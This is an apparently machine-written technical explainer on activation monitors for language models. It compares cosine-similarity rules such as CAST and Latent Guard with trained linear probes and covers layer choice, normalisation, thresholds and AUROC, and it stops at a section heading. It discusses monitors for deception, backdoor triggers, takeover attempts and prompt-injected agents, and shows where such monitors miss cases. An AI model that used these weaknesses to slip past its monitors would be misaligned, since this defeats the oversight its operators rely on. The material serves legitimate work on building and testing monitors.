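# Trained classifiers and cosine-similarity rules for monitoring language model activations

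## What an activation monitor measures

An activation monitor is a program that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and uses them to estimate whether the text has a property the operator cares about. That property is usually harmfulness, which roughly means that a well-behaved model should refuse the request. Researchers have also built monitors for deception, for hidden triggers that switch a model into bad behaviour, and for conversations in which a wrong answer could do serious damage. The monitor reduces the internal numbers to one score per input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The operator decides whether a flag blocks the reply or sends the input to a larger model or a human reviewer for a second check.

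Monitors commonly compute the score in one of two ways. A cosine rule measures how closely the direction of the model's internal state matches a reference direction, and flags the input when the similarity exceeds a fixed cutoff. A trained probe is a classifier, usually linear, with weights and an offset fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Both methods use the model's internal state as input, and their calculations are more similar than their names suggest.

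### Activations and the cost of reading them

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so a token's vector at any depth is its initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers before that point. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is the activation that most monitors read. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies four model families in which an activation has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

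Monitors depend on the empirical finding that many properties of a text correspond to directions in activation space, which has several thousand dimensions. If the activations of harmful prompts generally lie further along some direction than those of harmless prompts, the position along that direction is a usable score. There are exceptions, including features that a single direction cannot represent, but the pattern holds well enough for simple arithmetic to recover a good deal of information about the text.

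Scoring activations also takes little compute. The model has to compute its activations in order to reply, whether or not anyone is monitoring it, so monitoring adds only the scoring itself. For a linear score on one vector, that is a few thousand multiplications and a sum. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare this with using a second language model to check all the traffic of the first, which could double the compute if the checker is about as capable. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compute saving of six orders of magnitude for probes that performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out that a monitor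 that reads only the prompt can also finish before the model produces the first token of its reply. However, only the company that runs the model, or an auditor to whom it gives access, can read the activations.

The practice began as a diagnostic tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In one network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, as the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the approach to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking in language models, mostly without labels, and built an early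 lie detector by summing scores over the middle 20 layers. Safety monitors in the present sense soon followed. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, list several examples, including Roger's 2023 "coup probes", which separated ordinary outputs from synthetic takeover attempts, and later probes for backdoors and deceptive answers. By 2026 Google was running probes against cyber-attack misuse in publicly used versions of Gemini, its main language model.

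### Choosing a layer and a position

An 80-layer model processing a 200-token prompt produces 16,000 activations, and the designer of a monitor has to choose which of them to use.

Most builders choose a layer by trying many and keeping the one that works best on labelled data. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B this way. Nguyen and colleagues probed the same model for signs that it can tell a test from real use, and their strongest probes were at layers 23 and 24. The choice is often imprecise. When Tsatsos repeated the selection on eight overlapping portions of one dataset, the best layer for a 14-billion-parameter model varied between 27 and 45. Some monitors average their score over every layer instead of using just one.

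The token position also matters, because these models read from left to right and the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. The last token of the user's instruction is therefore the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. A few more tokens follow it, identical for every request. They belong to the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Mishra and colleagues read 15 models at both the last instruction token and the last template token, and found different signals. The score at the last instruction token was largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, while the score at the last template token followed the model's own decision. A monitor that reads the later position may therefore be measuring a planned refusal more than the harm in the request, and such a score cannot catch a harmful request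 that the model is entirely willing to answer.

A monitor can also combine many tokens, which is called pooling. It can take the mean, keep only the highest-scoring token, or learn from data how much weight to give each token. Of the six schemes that McKenzie and colleagues compared, using only the last token did consistently badly, while the mean and two kinds of weighted average did best. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it. This may not hold for other properties. An average dilutes the signal from one dangerous paragraph in a very long document, so Kramár and colleagues used maxima instead.

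### From a vector to a decision

Suppose the monitor has one vector x for the input and a direction v to compare it with. Three choices distinguish a cosine rule from a trained probe: how to find the direction, whether to normalise the activation, and where to put the threshold. A builder can make each choice independently.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Another way is principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences between the activations of paired prompts, which removed whatever the two prompts had in common. Training a probe finds the weights that best predict the labels, and the resulting direction can differ from the difference-of-means direction.

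Normalisation concerns the length of the activation. The plain dot product x · v, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, grows with the length of x. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

cos(x, v) = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have dot products of 3 and 6 with the vector v = (1, 0), so a dot-product threshold of 5 flags only the second. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, so no cosine threshold can separate them. This is a loss only if an activation's length carries information about harm in the model being monitored. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) chose cosine similarity in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* so that their method would depend on direction and ignore length.

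Normalisation also means that the order of scoring and pooling can matter. Averaging the activations and then taking a dot product gives the same result as taking a dot product for every token and averaging the scores. The two results can differ with cosine similarity, because each token's vector has its own length.

Residual streams contain a few coordinates with enormous values, which can dominate a cosine. Dividing by length doesn't correct this, because it scales every coordinate by the same factor. Tsatsos encountered the problem when comparing the direction for harmfulness in a base model with the same direction in a model derived from it. In one family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the split of the data. Tsatsos addressed this by standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Builders of trained probes often standardise,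 and builders of cosine rules can do the same.

A monitor's threshold can follow from its design or be chosen using data. Latent Guard, a cosine rule that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares an activation's similarity to the average harmful activation with its similarity to the average harmless one. Its threshold is zero, the score when the two similarities are equal. A trained linear probe scores an activation x as w · x + b, where w is the weights and b is the offset. Its natural threshold is also zero, but fitting sets b so that this score corresponds to an estimated probability of one half. Other builders choose a threshold using labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted mix of misses and false alarms on a separate validation set.

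Published monitors mix these options freely:

| Monitor | Source of the direction | Activation's length divided out? | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as described by Mishra and colleagues | the two class means | yes | zero, by design |
| Lee and colleagues | principal component analysis | yes | search on labelled prompts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | difference of class means | no | best balance of hits and false alarms on one labelled dataset |
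| Tsatsos | fitted weights | no | zero, the probe's default |

Nguyen and colleagues call their monitor a linear probe, but it is neither a cosine rule nor a classifier in the full sense. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses the name "cosine similarity probe" for a score built from the difference of two cosines. Because these names are unreliable, it is safer to compare monitors by how their builders made the three decisions. When a trained probe beats a cosine rule on some dataset, any of the three could be responsible.

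### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Once a monitor has a threshold, two rates describe its behaviour on a labelled test set. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare harmful inputs are in real traffic, which neither rate measures.

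To compare monitors without committing to a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area beneath it has a plainer reading, which Gao (2026) writes out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Draw one harmful and one harmless input at random, and call their scores S⁺ and S⁻. Then

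AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. Of the three decisions above, only the direction and the normalisation can change the AUROC, because moving the threshold does not alter the order of the scores.

An invented example shows how much this leaves out. A builder has set a threshold of 0.50, which worked on the original test prompts. Six new prompts arrive:

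| Prompt | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | harmless | 0.05 |
| What time do banks close on Fridays? | harmless | 0.12 |
| How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop? | harmless | 0.21 |
| Write a letter that threatens my neighbour. | harmful | 0.30 |
| Help me read my partner's messages in secret. | harmful | 0.36 |
| How do I forge a doctor's prescription? | harmful | 0.44 |

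The harmful prompt scores higher in all nine pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But at the threshold of 0.50 the monitor flags nothing, so its true-positive and false-positive rates are both zero. An operator who tracks only false positives might think it is working well. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor would have classified all six prompts correctly. With a threshold of 0.10, it would have flagged all three harmful prompts and two of the harmless ones.

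The opposite mistake is to compare monitors only at their default thresholds. Loosening a monitor's threshold makes it flag more harmful and harmless prompts alike, so one monitor may catch more harm than another only because its threshold is looser. Mishra and colleagues adjust the monitors they compare to flag the same number of harmless prompts, then count how many harmful prompts each catches. Another convention is to fix the false-positive rate at a level an operator could tolerate. The attention-based probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on their test data the best of their probes caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

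Failures like the one in the table also happen with real monitors. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public collection. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public collection, partly because those prompts score lower. The monitor's ranking of prompts was also worse on OR-Bench.

Gao tested a monitor that read the activations of an AI agent after it had taken in a web page or file with malicious instructions planted in it, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92 on single attempts. But at a threshold fixed beforehand to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. This limit was strict because each case comprised ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against it. The test also fell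 two cases short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance, so the paper marks the result as under-supported. Even if the monitor had detected two additional unsafe cases, it would have caught only 2 of 40.

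## How a cosine-similarity rule works

A cosine rule needs a reference vector and a cutoff, and two published rules obtain them in different ways. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), from Lee and colleagues, extracts one direction from thousands of prompts and then searches for the cutoff that works best with it. Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), needs only two class means and fixes the cutoff at zero.

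### The condition vector in CAST

CAST makes a model refuse some requests and answer the rest. It uses steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it generates text. Adding a vector that represents refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, the refusal vector raised the refusal rate from 19% to 98% on harmful prompts and from 1% to 92% on harmless ones. CAST therefore checks the prompt first and adds the refusal vector only if the check is positive. An operator could also use the check alone as a monitor that raises an alarm without steering the model.

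The check compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector. To build one for harmfulness, Lee and colleagues started from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, covering 45 categories of harm. They had a language model write 90 prompts for each category, 4,050 in all, and paired each one with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. This gives equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts but doesn't match their content. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, and the harmless one asks for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including tone or length, can therefore affect the vector.

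The model then reads all 8,100 prompts. At each layer, the builder averages each prompt's activations over all its tokens, subtracts a mean μ, and finds the first principal component of the results:

c = first principal component of {h₁⁺ − μ, h₁⁻ − μ, h₂⁺ − μ, h₂⁻ − μ, …}

Here h⁺ is the averaged activation of a harmful prompt, h⁻ is that of its harmless partner, and c is the condition vector for the layer.

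How much the labels affect c depends on how μ is defined. The paper describes μ as the mean of all the examples. Shuffling the labels would then not change c, because the calculation uses only the pooled vectors. The labels still matter indirectly, because they ensure that half the prompts are harmful, which makes the difference between the classes a large part of the total variation. Subtracting each pair's midpoint instead would make each row half the difference between a harmful activation and a harmless one, and c would depend directly on which prompts have which label.

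The software's history suggests that this detail matters. Lee reports fixing an error in the centring step of *activation_steering*, the code library that accompanies the paper, in July 2025. A month later the library gained a new default method, "pca_pairwise", whose name suggests centring pair by pair, with a note that it gives results closer to those in the paper. By default, the extraction function reads only the last token, whereas the paper's condition vectors average over the whole prompt. Anyone who reports a comparison with CAST should state which library version and settings produced the vector.

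### Searching for a layer, a cutoff and a sign

To score a prompt, CAST takes its activation h, finds the part of h that lies along c, and measures the cosine between h and that part:

score(h) = cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

Lee and colleagues also apply the tanh function to the projection, which limits every coordinate to between −1 and 1. They report that this makes the method more predictable. The check runs once, when the model first processes the prompt.

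Three settings remain: the layer, the cutoff, and whether to flag scores above the cutoff or below it. A grid search tries the combinations on the labelled training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 of 32 and a cutoff of 0.048, and the resulting rule flags a prompt when its similarity is below the cutoff. The harmful prompts were therefore less aligned with the condition vector for harm than the harmless prompts. This counterintuitive result follows from the formula, as derived below.

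Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which they had used to build the vectors. The table shows each model's setting and refusal rates before and after they added CAST.

| Model | Layer | Flags a score | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 8 | above 0.031 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
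| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 7 | above 0.139 | 80.7% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 3.2% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 15 | above 0.05 | 46.2% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 1.8% |
| Zephyr Beta | 2 | above 0.558 | 35.8% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 6.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 8 | below 0.04 | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 | below 0.048 | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 8 | below 0.065 | 25.8% → 83.3% | 2.4% → 3.0% |

These rates depend on both the check and the refusal vector, so they understate how often the check flags prompts wherever the refusal vector fails. For Hermes 2 Pro, a rough correction is to divide the increase in refusals under conditional steering by the increase under unconditional steering. The increases were 64 and 79 percentage points on harmful prompts, and 1.4 and 91 points on harmless ones. If the refusal vector works equally well on flagged and unflagged prompts, the check flagged about 81%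 of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. That assumption is not always safe, since in the larger Qwen model conditional steering produced slightly more refusals of harmful prompts than unconditional steering did.

The settings do not carry over from one model to another. Zephyr's cutoff is more than ten times that of Hermes 2 Pro, so copying either number to the other model would produce a useless monitor. The settings also vary by topic. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check for sexual content flags scores above 0.037 at layer 7, while the check for crime planning flags scores below 0.024 at layer 3. The code's comparison setting is easy to misread because it describes the cutoff, not the score. "Smaller" means the cutoff is smaller than the score, so the rule flags high scores.

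For these narrower topics, Lee and colleagues used better-matched examples. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary Alpaca prompts so that each touched on one of five topics but kept a similar sentence structure. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law. They computed each topic's vector from 700 prompts on that topic and 3,500 from the other categories. An operator can combine several such checks, for example by flagging a prompt if any of them is positive. Reversing a comparison makes the rule flag everything except the chosen topic. The reversed rule worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, probably because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. IBM Research has kept the method in a newer library for steering models, which *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues,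 2026) describes. *CAST* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues) demonstrates the check in that library on questions about legal matters.

Lee and colleagues found that performance levelled off early as they added training prompts, although the time needed to extract the vector kept growing in proportion to the number of prompts. They suggest that CAST draws on concepts the model already represents, so its success depends on how well the model represents the concept and how well the examples illustrate it. The rule's design is also consistent with the early plateau. A principal component changes little once the sample is large enough, and after that the rule has only a layer, a cutoff and a sign left to adjust.

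### Two averages in Latent Guard

Latent Guard needs no search. Its builder computes two class means at every layer, μ⁺ for harmful instructions and μ⁻ for harmless ones, and scores a new instruction by its similarity to each:

score(h) = (1/L) Σ [cos(h_l, μ_l⁺) − cos(h_l, μ_l⁻)], summed over the L layers

The rule classifies an instruction as harmless if the score is negative and flags it otherwise. Zhao and colleagues computed the means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and tested the rule on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They report that it performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

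The activations come from the last token of the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues chose this position after testing prompts that a model had handled wrongly. They computed one average activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then measured which average was closer to each harmful instruction that the model accepted and each harmless one that it refused. At the last instruction token, these mishandled prompts were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, they were closer to the average that matched the model's response, in line with what Mishra and colleagues later found.

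Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best cutoff, because the two classes overlap, and they leave a better estimate to future work. They also found that the direction of harmfulness differs between categories of risk. A single mean for all harmful examples blends these directions in proportion to how many examples of each category the builder included, so it may represent an uncommon kind of harm poorly.

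At a single layer, Latent Guard is closer to a trained probe than it looks. Write û for a vector u divided by its length. The score at one layer is then

ĥ · (μ̂⁺ − μ̂⁻)

and its sign depends only on the sign of h · (μ̂⁺ − μ̂⁻). This is a linear classifier whose weights are μ̂⁺ − μ̂⁻ and whose offset is zero. With the cutoff at zero, dividing by the length of h does not affect a single-layer decision. It matters once the rule averages over layers, because it stops a layer with very long activations from dominating the sum.

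Both of these rules use labelled data, although builders sometimes present cosine rules as an alternative to collecting it. Latent Guard uses 200 labels to compute its means. CAST uses 8,100, first to assemble a balanced set of prompts and then to choose a layer, a cutoff and a sign. The grid search for these settings is a form of training, since it adjusts the rule to reduce errors on labelled examples. Neither rule fits a separate weight to each of the several thousand coordinates, so the resulting vector may not be the one that best separates the classes.

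### What happens to the length and the shared offset

A cosine rule with a cutoff of θ flags an activation x when

x · v > θ |x| |v|

The right-hand side grows with the length of x. If the cutoff is positive, a longer activation therefore needs a larger component along v before the rule flags it, even if the extra length has nothing to do with harm. This matters mainly because a language model's activations often share a large component, whatever the prompt, that adds to their length but isn't a relevant feature.

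Four invented activations, each with two coordinates, show the effect. The second coordinate is 4 for the harmful prompts and 2 for the harmless ones. The first coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to harm. The reference direction is v = (0, 1), and the mean of the four activations is (10, 3).

| Prompt | Activation | Cosine with v | Activation minus the mean | Cosine with v after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
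| A, harmful | (10, 4) | 0.37 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| B, harmful | (14, 4) | 0.27 | (4, 1) | 0.24 |
| C, harmless | (10, 2) | 0.20 | (0, −1) | −1.00 |
| D, harmless | (6, 2) | 0.32 | (−4, −1) | −0.24 |

Before centring, all four cosines lie between 0.20 and 0.37, and the harmless prompt D scores higher than the harmful prompt B, so no cutoff can separate the classes. After centring, the cosines range from −1 to 1, and a cutoff of zero separates the classes.

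The plain dot product with v avoids this problem. It gives 4, 4, 2 and 2, so a cutoff of 3 works without centring. Subtracting the same mean from every activation changes every dot product by the same amount, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. In a trained linear probe, adjusting the offset b can cancel this change. Cosine similarity has no offset, and it divides each dot product by that activation's length, so centring can change the order of the scores.

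The Latent Guard rule makes the same two mistakes on these numbers, missing B and raising a false alarm on D. The harmful mean, (12, 4), and the harmless mean, (8, 2), point in almost the same direction, so the scores are tiny: 0.0074 for A, −0.0004 for B, −0.0066 for C and 0.0029 for D. If the builder first subtracts (10, 3) from the activations and both means, the scores become 0.89, 1.95, −0.89 and −1.95, and all four decisions are correct.

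Real activations can be just as lopsided. Under the formula without tanh, a CAST score of 0.048 means that the component along c accounts for only 0.23% of the activation's squared length. Two unrelated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the number in Hermes 2 Pro, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Cosines are not always this close to zero, however. Zhao and colleagues measured cosines with a refusal direction that averaged 0.57 for refused instructions and −0.14 for accepted ones, which leaves a wide gap in which to set a cutoff.

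Centring requires only a mean, which the builder can compute from unlabelled prompts. The mean depends on which prompts go into it, so a monitor that uses the mean from one kind of traffic may need a new one for another.

### Why CAST cannot tell h from −h

The formula for CAST's score hides an absolute value. This is a derivation from the published formula, and not a measurement. The dot product of h with its projection is (c · h)² / (c · c), and the length of the projection is |c · h| / |c|. Dividing the first by the second and by the length of h gives

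cos(h, proj_c h) = |c · h| / (|c| |h|) = |cos(h, c)|

The score is never negative, and h and −h have the same score. This is also true of the version with tanh. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing h also reverses the transformed projection, so the cosine between them does not change. However, the tanh score can change with the length of h, because tanh shrinks large coordinates proportionally more than small ones. In the library's documentation, Lee lists a condition projector and a function that returns the cosine similarity of two tensors, which matches the formula. A builder can check any version of the code for this symmetry by comparing the scores of h and −h.

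Because the score ignores sign, it would carry no information about harm if the activations were centred. In the table above, A and C would both score 1.00, and B and D would both score 0.24. CAST avoids this problem because it centres activations only when it extracts the condition vector. The library's saved vector file contains the directions and the share of variance they explain, but no mean to subtract from new activations. The shared component therefore stays in h when CAST computes the score. If that component is large enough along c, it pushes both classes to the same side of zero, where taking the absolute value does not remove the difference between them.

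This also explains how harmful prompts can score lower than harmless ones. If the shared component in the example were (10, −3) instead of (10, 3), prompt A would become (10, −2) and prompt C would become (10, −4). The absolute cosines would be 0.20 for A and 0.37 for C, so the builder would have to flag scores below the cutoff. Lee and colleagues say the comparison sign varies because layers represent the same condition in different directions. More specifically, the formula shows that the comparison sign depends on which class lies closer to zero along c. The search cannot be correcting for the arbitrary sign of a principal component, because replacing c with −c leaves CAST's score unchanged.

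Because the score is the absolute value of the cosine, a rule that flags scores below 0.048 flags every activation whose cosine with c is between −0.048 and 0.048. If harmless prompts have a cosine of around 0.08 and harmful ones around 0.02, a prompt at −0.06 is further from the harmless prompts than the harmful ones are, but it scores 0.06 and the rule does not flag it. Using the signed cosine would avoid this error without extra computation.

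### Directions from a few contrast sentences

A builder can get a direction from far fewer examples by writing two sentences that differ in the property of interest, running both through the model, and subtracting one activation from the other. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried this on a backdoored model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. One of their directions came from the difference between "Say some cheerful inspiring words" and "Say some bad terrible ugly curse words". Another came from a sentence asking for something the model usually says and one asking for something it usually doesn't.

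They scored 313 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and 313 harmless prompts that GPT-4.1 had written to resemble the requests in form. The directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a good result for directions built from two sentences. They did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, probably because the sentences differ in tone or familiarity, which has little to do with a trigger phrase that the builder has never seen. Replacing the cosine with a dot product gave very similar results, so the length of the activation made little difference in this test.

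An experiment on the same model shows why the balance of examples matters to a method like CAST. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis to the 626 original prompts and 313 triggered ones, the triggered prompts separated from the originals, but they did not when only 10 triggered prompts were included. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class and the class means are a distance D apart, the separation between the classes contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. Going from 313 triggered prompts to 10 cuts this contribution by a factor of about 14, and other differences between prompts then dominate the main components. The contribution is largest when p is one half, the balance Lee and colleagues created by using labels.

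Zhong and Raghunathan also cite the AxBench benchmark, on which the F1 score of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 when half the examples were positive to 0.038 when 1% were. Part of that drop is due to the rarity of positives, which would lower any detector's F1 score.

Their own method finds its directions without any example prompts. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the directions in which the difference has the largest effect on the outputs. The monitor records the highest and lowest cosine that ordinary traffic produces along each direction, and flags any input that falls outside that range. Setting these cutoffs also requires no labels, but it does require a lot of traffic. If the inputs are independent draws from the same source, the chance that the n-th input sets a new high or low is at most about 2/n for each direction. With t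 directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so this bound falls below 1% only after some 256,000 inputs. In the backdoor experiments, the measured rates were already below 1%.

In eight of the nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the completions that followed a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model began its reply. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that trigger's words were common in the traffic they used to set the ranges. A different set of trigger words gave a much better result. A builder with even a few labelled examples of the trigger could have noticed the problem in advance.

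## How a trained classifier works

A trained linear probe fits a separate weight for each coordinate of the activation, unlike CAST and Latent Guard. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, an optimisation procedure sets 4,096 weights w and one offset b.

### From labelled prompts to a score

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used a typical procedure to train probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief).

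Training a classifier begins with choosing which tokens it reads. For deception, both examples in a pair contain the same true fact with its last five words removed. A system prompt before the fact tells the model to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The classifier reads only the tokens of the fact, because the system prompt would reveal the label. For high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio excluded the chat template, which is identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

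The builder then standardises the activations, replacing each coordinate x_j with (x_j − m_j) / s_j, where m_j and s_j are its mean and standard deviation over the training set. Next, the fitting procedure finds w and b while penalising large weights, which is called regularisation. The builder chooses the strength of the penalty.

Cross-validation can choose both the layer and the penalty. The builder divides the training examples into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, measures its AUROC on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The builder then picks the setting with the best average. Matched examples should stay in the same part, or the probe will be tested on texts whose matches were in its training data. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes conversations and layer 19 for sycophancy. To save time, they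 ran this search with difference-of-means scores, and they took the penalty from earlier work on deception. The choice of layer 12 was close to arbitrary, since the average AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20.

With plenty of data, a single validation set is enough. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) sets aside a fifth of about 87,000 labelled training texts for validation. In either case, the best setting's score is slightly too high because it was picked as the best of many, so the builder needs separate test data to measure performance.

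To score a new prompt, the monitor has to standardise its activation with the same m and s as in training. The builder can fold this step into the weights:

w_j′ = w_j / s_j, and b′ = b − Σ w_j m_j / s_j

The monitor then computes the score w′ · x + b′ directly from the raw activation. A logistic regression probe can convert this score into an estimated probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

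### What logistic regression and the support vector machine minimise

Let the label y_i be +1 for a harmful training example and −1 for a harmless one, and define

m_i = y_i (w · x_i + b)

This number, the margin, is positive when the example is on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the example moves further from the boundary. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, meaning a penalty on the squared length of w, minimises

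½|w|² + C Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i))

The linear support vector machine (SVM) minimises

½|w|² + C Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)

A small C means strong regularisation. Some papers report λ = 1/C instead. Bajwa and Poesio used a λ of 10, which corresponds to a C of 0.1 under the usual convention. Because the loss is summed over all examples, doubling the dataset at a fixed C weakens the penalty relative to the loss.

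The two objectives differ in how much influence each example has. At the minimum, both methods produce weights of the form

w = Σ a_i y_i x_i

so the weight vector is a sum of the training activations, with harmful ones counted positively and harmless ones negatively. For logistic regression, a_i = C / (1 + e^(m_i)). For the SVM, a_i is C when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. Only an example with a margin of exactly 1 can have a value in between.

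| Margin | Position of the example | Influence a_i / C in logistic regression | Influence a_i / C in the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | wrong side | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | correct side, close | 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | correct side | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | correct side, far away | 0.01 | 0 |

If a builder adds a thousand harmless prompts about cooking, all far from the boundary, the SVM's weights do not change and the logistic regression weights change slightly. The difference-of-means direction may change a lot, because it gives every harmless example the same influence. It has the same form as the other two, with a_i equal to one divided by the number of examples in example i's class.

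When C is very small, w is close to zero and all examples in a class have nearly the same margin, so they have nearly the same influence. Logistic regression with an unpenalised offset then gives the difference-of-means direction, and so does the SVM if the classes are the same size. When C is large, the penalty is weak. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that if a boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin direction as the penalty approaches zero. This is also the SVM's solution for large C. The strength of the penalty can therefore matter more than the choice between the two methods.

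### Discriminant analysis and the nearest class mean

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) arrives at a set of weights without iterative fitting. It assumes that the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the two classes are equally common, LDA flags x when

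(x − μ⁺)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ⁺) < (x − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ⁻)

Each side is a squared distance from x to a class mean, in which a difference counts for less along directions where activations vary a lot. The terms that are quadratic in x are the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is a linear rule with weights

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

These weights also maximise the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives this property as the classical definition of the method. If the Gaussian assumptions hold, no other score has a higher AUROC, and with enough data logistic regression finds the same direction.

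Now let Σ be the identity matrix, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Both sides of the inequality become ordinary squared distances, and the rule flags x when it is closer to the harmful mean than to the harmless one. Expanding the squares gives

x · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) > ½ (|μ⁺|² − |μ⁻|²)

The weights are now the difference of means, and the cutoff lies midway between the two class means. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps this direction but fits one number, the offset, with logistic regression.

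Latent Guard at a single layer is almost the same as the nearest-class-mean rule, but it compares angles instead of distances. When the two class means have equal length, the two rules make identical decisions. In the earlier four-prompt example, where the means were (12, 4) and (8, 2), Latent Guard misclassified two prompts. The nearest-class-mean rule, with weights (4, 2) and an offset of −46, scores the four prompts at 2, 18, −2 and −18, all with the correct sign, without centring.

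### What the covariance adds

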